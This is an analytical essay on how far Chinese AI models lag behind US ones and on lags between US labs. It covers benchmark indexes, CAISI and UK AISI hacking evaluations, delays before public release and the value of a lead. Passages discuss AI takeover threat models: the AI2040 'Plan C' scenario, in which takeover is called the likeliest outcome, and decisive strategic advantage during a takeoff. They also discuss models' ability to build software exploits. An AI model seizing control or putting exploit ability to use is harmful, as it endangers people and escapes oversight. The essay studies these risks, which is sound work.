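Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's lag behind the United States is similar to the lag of open models behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that China lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, using ECI scores for January 2023 to December 2025. Every frontier model in that period was American.

Epoch's rule that scores within 1 point of each other count as equal can change the result by months. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model that scored 145.3 points. The first American model more than a point ahead of it was OpenAI's o3, from April, with 146.8, so China was 8.5 months behind. If o3 had scored half a point lower, it would have counted as equal to Qwen3-Max, and the lag would have been about two months shorter. The uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max's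 score is 13 points wide.

The seven-month average is more reliable than the lag on any single day, because errors of this kind partly cancel out over three years. But it covers the whole period, including the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, so it is a weak guide to the lag today.

### CAISI's eight months

CAISI based its estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own tests. It gave the model nine benchmarks in five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and committed to the list before seeing any results. Two of the nine were not public: PortBench, which CAISI built, and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation.

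In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. But on CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. The 199-point difference means that Opus 4.6's odds of solving a given task are about 3.1 times V4 Pro's (10^(199/400)). If Opus 4.6 solves a task half the time, V4 Pro should solve it 24 percent of the time.

The two sets of results conflict mainly because they come from different tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five public science and mathematics benchmarks that CAISI used. V4 Pro lost by 5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, and by 14 to 17 points on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. For mathematics alone, there was good reason to accept DeepSeek's account.

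CAISI wrote in its evaluation that the American frontier "tends to lead" by roughly eight months, which describes a steady lag. The Decoder took the evaluation to mean that China was falling behind, and an online discussion of it was titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. CAISI did not claim this. The gap in capability can grow while the lag in months stays the same, but the evaluation contains no evidence that the lag was growing.

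### Can outsiders trust tests they can't see?

One commenter in that discussion thought DeepSeek had probably tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks, but also gave a less charitable reading, that the US government had found American models to be best on tests that only it could run. Even an impartial tester can bias a comparison by missing more setup errors for some models than for others. The commenter would not have been surprised if Chinese testers had reached the opposite conclusion.

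Critics have some reason to be suspicious of CAISI, given its history. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The government had directed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to study models from China, and in the same evaluation CAISI counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

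Small choices of setup matter. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it helped the Chinese model by using a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without the prompt, which is enough to reverse the order on tests where every leading model scores above 90 percent. CAISI also ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that the models were working properly.

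The best answer to the critics is that tests from different owners give similar results. GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by similar odds on PortBench, which outsiders can't see, on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a private foundation controls, and on a hacking test that CAISI built from publicly available challenges. PortBench could be badly biased without changing the overall result much, because it is one of two software tests and software is one of five equally weighted fields. V4 Pro also scores about a point below GPT-5 on Epoch's index, which CAISI does not control.

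GLM-5.2 shows why a private test is useful. Z.ai described the model's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It scored 75 percent on the public SWE-bench Verified, close to the older Opus 4.6's 79 percent, but it scored 42 percent on the private PortBench, compared with 60 percent for Opus 4.6. PortBench tests rewriting a program in another language, which is a different skill from fixing bugs. That could explain some of the difference, but training aimed at a well-known public test would produce the same pattern.

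The criticism of CAISI's cost comparison is stronger. CAISI excluded American models that did much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. This is a fair comparison of two models of similar ability, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's scale and the margins of error overlap. But it doesn't show how much a customer of one of the large American models would save by switching, because the selection rule excluded those models.

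The cost results also show that CAISI sometimes reports findings that favor China. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. Seven months later it reported that DeepSeek had the cheaper model on most tests.

### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3

CAISI's evaluations roughly track how far Chinese models lag behind US ones. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test, but lower on hacking and software tasks than Claude Opus 4, which was then five and a half months old. V4 Pro matched GPT-5 the following April, and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 in June. Judged by the closest US match, the lag fell from eight and a half months to six in less than eight weeks.

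The individual scores give little support for such a fast improvement. CAISI reported results for both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on eight benchmarks. On seven, the two models scored within about 2 percentage points of each other, and on the eighth, which tested hacking, GLM-5.2 led by about 7 points. CAISI's results table for GLM-5.2 also includes no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly. Much of the two-month change could therefore come from the different selection of tests and the four-month jump between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

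News reports that summer described a rapidly closing gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence, whose analysts found that China's performance shortfall had dropped from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called the American lead "gone".

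Axios based this mostly on votes. On the Arena leaderboard, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps). On general text questions, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 percent less. These results are good evidence that Moonshot had caught up in some popular uses of AI, but they don't establish that it had caught up in general. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was about five months behind.

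A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills. In one test, models had to build attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2.

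The joint assessment does not convert these results into months. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the Chrome test. GPT-5.5, which is 12 weeks older, had scored 41 percent when CAISI ran the test earlier, so the lag in this skill was probably at least three months. It could have been much longer, because the published results don't include an older American model that Kimi K3 matched. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. An ordinary customer trying to build such attacks would have found them less useful than these results suggest.

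### China's position in December 2026

In October China Daily put the US-China gap at about 3 percent, close to Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent in the spring. But on 8 December the Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 points (28 percent) behind Claude Fable 5.2.

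In January the gap on this index was only 4 points, but much of the increase since then could come from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis introduced a new edition on 27 October, in which it raised the weight of tests with unpublished questions or answers from 45 to 60 percent and gave 55 percent of the total to four complex tasks for agents. Chinese models did badly on some of the new tests. On one where models carry out research by themselves, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent.

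The change since October is easier to interpret because all the scores come from the same edition. The best American score rose from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in six weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models during that time. In China, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 2 December. It scored 42, which was 10 points more than GLM-5.3 but still behind the best Chinese model.

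Even with an 18-point gap, China may be only about three months behind. MiniMax-M4 has the same score as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by Raschka's count was 93 days behind on 3 December. If MiniMax-M4 is no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, China was 98 days behind on 8 December.

China appears to be much further behind on the ECI, partly because scores for the newest Chinese models are missing. The highest published overall score for a Chinese model seems to be Kimi K3's 157.3, almost 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI passed 157.3 with GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so Kimi K3 is now nine months behind the frontier. Nine months is best treated as an upper limit on China's lag in general ability, since Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 are newer. The lag may well be longer in computer security, where Barry measured GLM-5.3 at six to seven months behind, than in general ability.

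*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* forecast that China would reach an ECI score of 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, between 28 December 2026 and 18 June 2027. There is no sign yet of a published score at that level for a Chinese model.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may already be close. On the Artificial Analysis scale that Raschka used, it beat every public closed model older than Claude Fable 5.1, including Claude Fable 5. Claude Fable 5.1 scores about 164 on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5 about 162.5. Kimi K3 scored one to three points lower on the ECI than its Artificial Analysis score implied, and the same difference would put Kimi K3.1 Pro between 159 and 163. This conversion between the two indexes is rough, so the forecast remains open.

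Chinese models have mostly lost their price advantage on the Artificial Analysis tests. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 15 points higher. CAISI's spring comparison, in which DeepSeek's model was usually cheaper, no longer reflects current prices well.

### Lags between companies

A country's lag is the lag of its best company, and in China that company keeps changing. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax have each had the strongest Chinese model at some point since November 2025. DeepSeek, whose R1 was the first Chinese model to come close to the frontier, had no model in the top twenty on the Artificial Analysis index in December. Each company has therefore been further behind than China as a whole for much of the time.

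To compare companies, one can fit a straight line to the ECI frontier and convert each company's best score into a date on that line. Since April 2024 the line has risen by about 15 points a year. The table gives each company's smallest and largest lags up to February 2026. A negative lag means the company was ahead of the line.

| Company | Smallest lag in months | Largest lag in months |
|---|---|---|
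| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

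Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had their smallest and largest lags within a single month. Anthropic was 7.1 months behind just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 1.2 months behind just after. That release cut its lag by about six months, more than the usual gap between Anthropic and its American rivals. OpenAI was almost six months behind the line in September 2024, just before its first reasoning models put it in the lead.

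For the companies near the top, these lags mostly measure the time since each one's last major model release. Mistral's and Meta's lags, by contrast, were largest at the end of the period and still growing, because neither company had released a model near the frontier since the summer of 2024. Meta has since released its Muse models, and Huxiu reports that even the lightweight Muse Ember outscores DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

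First place on the ECI passed from one company to another at least eight times between September 2024 and November 2026:

| Date | New leader | Model | Time in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 months |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 days |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 7.1 months |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 days |
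| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.9 months |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 3 to 5 months |
| September or October 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | under 2.5 months |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | level with OpenAI after 8 days |

The last column counts the whole time a company stayed in front, including with its later models. OpenAI led on 94 percent of days from September 2024 to June 2026, so the contest was less even than it looks from the number of changes. Google led twice in that period, for a total of 39 days. Anthropic last led in the summer of 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

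Most of these changes involved small differences in score. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

Revisions to the scores can change who led and for how long. In Epoch's scores from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was still 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, so Google would have kept first place into the new year. The number of lead changes would have risen to ten if xAI's Grok 4, which scored slightly higher than o3 in July 2025, had also beaten OpenAI's o3-pro.

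Epoch's new statistical method shows how uncertain a narrow lead is. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave a 72 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. That left a 28 percent chance that Anthropic had the stronger model while OpenAI was officially ahead. The probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than the older Claude Fable 5.1 was 99 percent.

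The leading companies are much further apart in computing power. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips by the end of 2026, five times as much as ByteDance's AI research team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

### Five points and eight days

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, which Bogaart and colleagues also give as the release date. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI, putting Anthropic 5 points ahead of the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, the frontier takes 4.3 months to rise 5 points.

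OpenAI took eight days to catch up with Claude Fable 5.2. It released the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, according to Huxiu, and Epoch reported the same day that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the index.

The estimate of 4.3 months was probably too high, even as a conversion of points into time. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, so the frontier had risen by 11.5 points in the five months before the release, or 27 points a year. At that pace, a 5-point gap equals 2.2 months. The gap was also provisional, because GPT-6 Astra's score had already risen from 166 to 169 since its release. Another revision of similar size could remove more than half of Anthropic's lead or add as much to it.

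The timing of releases explains most of the rest. Suppose two companies always have the same underlying ability, improve by 14 points a year, and each release a model every four months, with company A releasing eight days before company B. On the day of A's release, B's newest public model is 114 days old, and A leads by 4.4 points. Eight days later, B releases a model that is 0.3 points better than A's, and B stays ahead for almost four months. The public scores show a large lead for A and then a tiny one for B, although neither company was ever ahead in underlying ability.

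A large gap in points can therefore be a very short lead in time when the follower is about to release a new model. Dividing the gap by the pace of progress misses this because it assumes that the follower starts from its latest public model. OpenAI, for example, had presumably almost finished GPT-6.2 Astra when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. MiniMax and Moonshot released their newest models around the same time without closing the gap, so this explanation fits China's position less well.

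Other tests differ on which of the two American companies was ahead after 17 November. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 65 points to 62. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. Lee had found a similar split between the companies' previous models. GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 was second overall but led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

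## Unreleased models and the lead that public tests miss

OpenAI could match Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days only because it already had a nearly finished model. Outsiders can seldom test such a model before its release, so they measure the lag between release dates rather than the true lag, which is the time between the dates when each developer first had the capability.

Suppose the leader first has an ability on date A and releases a model with it after a delay of d_L. The follower first has the same ability on date B and releases its model after a delay of d_F. The measured lag is then (B + d_F) − (A + d_L), while the true lag is B − A. Rearranging gives

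true lag = measured lag + d_L − d_F.

If the measured lag is five months, but the leader waited four months to release its model and the follower waited one, the true lag is eight months. Equal delays cancel out, so the measured lag would be correct even if both had waited a year.

### Three known delays

Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 a full 218 days before releasing it. It therefore had the model in August 2022, almost four months before it launched ChatGPT. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 that month. The model may have changed before its release, since developers often keep adjusting a model's behavior after the main training run.

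OpenAI also announced o3 long before customers could use it. Epoch AI lists its publication date as 20 December 2024 and its release date as 16 April 2025, 117 days later.

The dates for Claude Mythos Preview are more precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. Anthropic gave its staff an early version after the review, on 24 February 2026. It announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, but offered it only to organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Claude Fable 5 became available to the public on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview.

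Fable 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview. It shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. The 105-day delay is therefore for a level of ability rather than a particular model. The February version may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April, which is one reason *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts from 7 April instead.

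The table adds each delay to the time a Chinese developer took to catch up after the American release. The first two catch-up dates come from ECI scores. The third is the date Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis scale.

| American model | Company known to have it | Public release | Delay in months | Chinese model catches up | Measured lag in months | Lag plus delay in months |
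|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7.2 | May 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| o3 | December 2024 | April 2025 | 3.8 | January 2026 | 9.4 | 13.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 3.4 | November 2026 | 4.9 | 8.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, scores about as high on the ECI as the estimate for Mythos Preview. Starting from its release instead would make the measured lag in the last row 47 days longer and the delay 47 days shorter, so the sum would still be 8.3 months.

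Adding the delays lengthens each lag by three to seven months, but the lags still get shorter from row to row. This supports Cloutier and colleagues' reply to the objection that open models now seem to catch up faster only because OpenAI and Anthropic spend longer on safety testing than their Chinese rivals. They replied that long delays are not new, and GPT-4's was twice as long as Fable 5's. However, three models are too few to establish a trend in delays.

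The last column is also accurate only if Chinese developers release their models as soon as they have them. Any delay would make the true lag shorter, and no Chinese developer seems to have published a date of first internal use. Outside evaluators don't provide these dates either. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR lists its reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", and it published its DeepSeek-R1 report six weeks after the model's release.

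*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* includes a guess that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month to the true gap. That would increase Kimi K3's lag from about five months to six. If Moonshot held Kimi K3.1 Pro back for as long as Anthropic held back its own model, the 4.9 months measured in the table would need no adjustment.

### What internal models reveal

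Anthropic's staff were probably using a model well ahead of the best public model in February 2026. On 24 February that was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 156.6 in Epoch AI's May table. Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 is more than 4 points higher, or nearly four months of progress at the usual pace. The estimate is uncertain, and the early version staff used may have scored lower.

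Mathematical results from the autumn suggest that Anthropic has continued to hold stronger systems than it sells. In October it published a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a central problem in computer science, which disproved a standard assumption about how hard that problem is. According to Anthropic's paper on the algorithm, an internal Claude model working without human input came up with the core idea on 16 October. Anthropic released its next flagship model, Claude Fable 5.2, 24 days later. If that was the internal model, Anthropic had it for at least 24 days before the public did.

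Internal models were still in use after that release. On 2 December, 23 days later, Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model had found the argument.

These results are weaker evidence about the size of the hidden lead. A company can give its own model far more computing power than a customer would pay for, so a new proof may come from a longer search as well as from a better model. A proof also has no score that can be compared with the scores of public models. METR's October assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence because it used scores from unreleased models.

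### Why companies wait

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic said its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company spent the next few months building safeguards, and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before Fable 5's launch.

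To release Fable 5 sooner, Anthropic made its filters stricter than it would have liked. These filters pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The launch of Fable 5 therefore did not end the delay in those fields, because only approved users could use the full capabilities, through Mythos 5. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on hacking would have measured the safeguards or Opus 4.8, and could have concluded that followers were much closer than they were.

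Cost can be another reason to delay a release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. It still expected very high demand, and planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks unless capacity allowed more. A developer short of chips may prefer to keep an expensive model for its own researchers until it can offer similar ability more cheaply.

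Governments can delay or interrupt a release. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. A lag counted from 9 June does not account for the 19 days when the model was unavailable. Anthropic has since promised to expand the government's early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. This could delay future launches.

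*Beware delaying public deployment* lists other legal causes of delay. The US government also restricted the release of GPT-5.6, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a risk assessment before releasing a frontier model. The EU's AI Act has similar requirements for models sold in Europe.

Secrecy could produce the longest delays. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with sole use of a model that speeds up research has strong reason to keep it to itself, and that companies may never release some important systems. The formula has no release date to use for such a system, and the system's ability would enter the public record only when another developer released an equally good model.

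When a developer delays a model's public release, its lead can grow even as public tests show it shrinking. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that public release helps rivals, but argues for releasing models early because a wide gap between internal and public models concentrates power and leaves society less prepared for what comes next. It tentatively advises delaying public release only if development and internal use slow down too.

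### When a change in delay looks like a change in the lead

Suppose the follower is always seven months behind, and both sides release their models one month after finishing them. The lag between their releases is then seven months. If the leader starts releasing its models four months after finishing them, the measured lag falls to four months. When the leader goes back to a one-month delay, the measured lag returns to seven. An observer could wrongly conclude that the follower gained three months and then lost them.

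*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* suggests that Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier in the summer of 2026 partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models in an uncertain legal situation. It says GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably both finished training by then. If so, Anthropic had Fable 5.1 for at least six weeks before releasing it around the start of September. The gap between American and Chinese models did widen in the autumn, but faster American progress could also explain that.

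When the delay before release shrinks, the leader also appears to speed up. The frontier rose by 11.5 ECI points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, or 27 points a year. If Anthropic had Fable 5.2 for only 30 days before releasing it (an assumed figure), compared with 105 days for the ability in Fable 5, then seven and a half months of research would separate the two models, and the underlying pace would be about 18 points a year. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is less affected by this error because it uses internal data.

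Like a fixed lag, a fixed release delay hides more ability when progress is faster. A delay of 105 days hides 4 points of progress if models improve by 14 points a year, and almost 8 points if they improve by 27 points a year.

### Records that would reveal the true lag

Developers could publish the date their staff first used each model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. The date would be much more useful with a benchmark score for that early version, which may be weaker than the one the company releases.

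Outside evaluations can establish the latest date by which a company had a model, since it must have the model before it can let anyone test it. METR dates its report on GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June, 13 days before the model's launch. But it dates its GPT-5 report to the day of that model's release, so the date doesn't show how long OpenAI had already had the model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods for which evaluators had access, though developers often don't disclose them and may give evaluators a different version from the one they release.

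Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on companies volunteering access, often for short periods. Evaluators who work inside a company could record when each model arrived and test it immediately. METR has proposed a way for developers to work with it to produce and publish evidence about their internal AI development.

Regulatory filings could provide a more regular record. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, explains that New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all require reports on the risks of internal use. The paper recommends a new report whenever a developer starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Dated reports would show when each large advance arrived, although companies would send some details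 only to regulators. The rules also vary in how far they cover models that a company uses only for research.

Calculating China's true lag would require the same dates from Chinese developers. With dates from American companies alone, analysts could calculate the lag only by assuming that Chinese developers release every model immediately. Any delay before release would make the true lag shorter, by an amount analysts couldn't determine.

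## How large a lead has to be to matter

Whether a lead of a few months is large depends on what someone wants to do with it or about it. Each measure suits a different question:

| Question | Measure that fits |
|---|---|
| How long can the leader pause before a rival overtakes it? | Forward-looking lag |
| When will a dangerous ability spread? | Date when followers reach a fixed level of ability |
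| Which followers can keep up? | Gap in effective compute |
| Which side would win a direct contest? | Capability gap |

### Time for a pause

A leader that stops improving stays ahead until the follower has covered the gap, and that time is the forward-looking lag. A leader that only slows down has longer. If the gap is G points, the follower gains b points a month and the leader now gains a, then

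time until overtaken = G / (b − a).

If a leader is 8 points ahead and the follower gains 14 points a year, the follower will catch up about seven months after the leader stops improving. If the leader instead slows to 7 points a year, catching up will take almost fourteen months. Both figures assume that the follower keeps its pace, which it might not do if it learns largely from the leader's models.

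*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a draft plan that treats the lead as a budget of this kind. In its "Plan C" scenario, a responsible company is in front, and competitors will overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its models until they could take over AI research and safety work, because more capable models can do more safety work in a month. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It saves a little because the AI systems that take charge afterwards also need time to proceed safely. Even so, according to the draft, an AI takeover is arguably the scenario's most likely outcome, since a year or less is too short to make the risk small.

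*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that a lead of two years instead of two months could be decisive for safety. Its example is a six-month delay in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Chinese models were three to nine months behind in December 2026, depending on the test, so that delay would use up most of the American lead or exceed it. The essay dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" and relies on the lead, whereas Lifland concluded from the same shortage of time that an agreement is probably necessary. Lifland's conclusion follows more easily from the numbers, because the United States would fall behind if it paused alone for longer than its lead.

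The budget also depends on who pauses. If Anthropic had stopped alone after releasing Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI would have caught up in eight days. If all the American companies had stopped together, the nearest follower would have been China, months behind. The roadmap describes one case in which better security could matter less. If China advances mainly by using leaked American models and methods, American companies could slow down early and lose almost none of their lead, because China would slow down with them.

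### Abilities that are dangerous at any distance

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, asks among other things whether artificial general intelligence would alter the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive abilities to more people. The effect on the nuclear balance depends on the gap between states, while the spread of destructive abilities depends on whether a model passes an absolute threshold. A model that can guide a small group through making a biological weapon is dangerous whether it trails the world's best model by one month or three years.

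Situational Awareness gives the example of North Korea, which has a national bioweapons program but limited ability to genetically engineer organisms, according to American assessments. An AI system that removed this limit would make the program more dangerous, and North Korea would not need to be anywhere near the frontier to use it.

The time lag still matters because it determines how much warning the world gets. If closed models cross a dangerous threshold in January and open-weight models are six months behind, defenders have until July to prepare. Anthropic used such a period when it limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, giving software maintainers time to repair flaws before followers had a similar model. A wider capability gap gives defenders no extra time if the lag stays at six months. If someone stole the leader's weights, the warning period would end at once.

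Tests for misuse should therefore check whether a model can do the dangerous thing at all. Kimi K3 produced none of the most serious attacks in the Chrome test, which was reassuring however far ahead the American models were. If a later open model does produce them, that will be worrying even if the model is far behind the frontier.

### Who can keep up

A follower's benchmark score measures what it has already built, while its chips and methods help predict what it can build next. A follower that has nearly caught up by distilling the leader's models may stall if the leader withholds its next model and the follower lacks the compute to make the same advance itself.

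Situational Awareness forecast that American companies' better methods might soon be worth as much as a training cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. At the growth rates given earlier for effective compute, a tenfold advantage corresponds to a lead of 12 to 14 months, and a hundredfold advantage to 24 to 28 months. But the essay warned that China could steal the methods, and that it might outbuild the United States because it adds electricity supply much faster. So far a shortage of good chips has held China back more than a shortage of power, as the comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 suggests. A lead in methods can also disappear faster than a lead in chips, because a spy can copy a method in a day, while a follower that needs ten times as many chips has to buy or make them.

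### The length of the lag and the length of the takeoff

The largest claims about leads concern decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage that would allow "complete world domination". People who favor racing usually describe something less extreme. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that Amodei has written of "robust military superiority". This takes a smaller lead, because a country can have military superiority over a rival without being able to rule it.

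Bostrom compares the lag between rival projects with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader completes it before the second project starts its own. If the takeoff is much longer than the lag, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time.

*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, reports that leaders in past technology races were ahead by a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, 49 months after the United States. The first American satellite reached orbit less than four months after Sputnik, and the first American astronaut reached orbit ten months after Yuri Gagarin. With lags like these, a takeoff lasting a few weeks would probably have only one participant, while one lasting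 decades would have several.

Even a lag much shorter than the takeoff can produce a large gap in capability if progress accelerates. For example, if a takeoff consists of six tenfold improvements that take 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days, the leader finishes on day 63. A follower that started a week later has completed only the first three improvements by then, so it is a thousand times less capable. It will catch up within a week unless the leader uses that week to stop it.

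The atomic bomb is a useful test because the American lead was long and the weapon was powerful. But the United States did not use its monopoly to take over the world. Commenters on KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One thought that attacks on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, might have succeeded. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few bombs might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. A government that thought dominance and destruction equally likely would probably not take the risk, so the outcome doesn't show whether the monopoly made a takeover possible.

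### Thirty years, or a few months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to estimate how long a lead would have to be to matter. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Using the Elo scale to compare countries' ability to wage war, he rated the Germany of 1939 about 400 points above the whole world of 1910, which gives it about a 90 percent chance of winning. In naval warfare, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years.

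He conjectures that the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, from 30 years at the industrial pace to 3 years at 10 times that pace and 0.3 years (just under four months) at 100 times. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the tenfold speedup with a century of progress in a decade. Jet aircraft, radar, the atomic bomb, satellite reconnaissance and everything else invented since 1925 would arrive within ten years.

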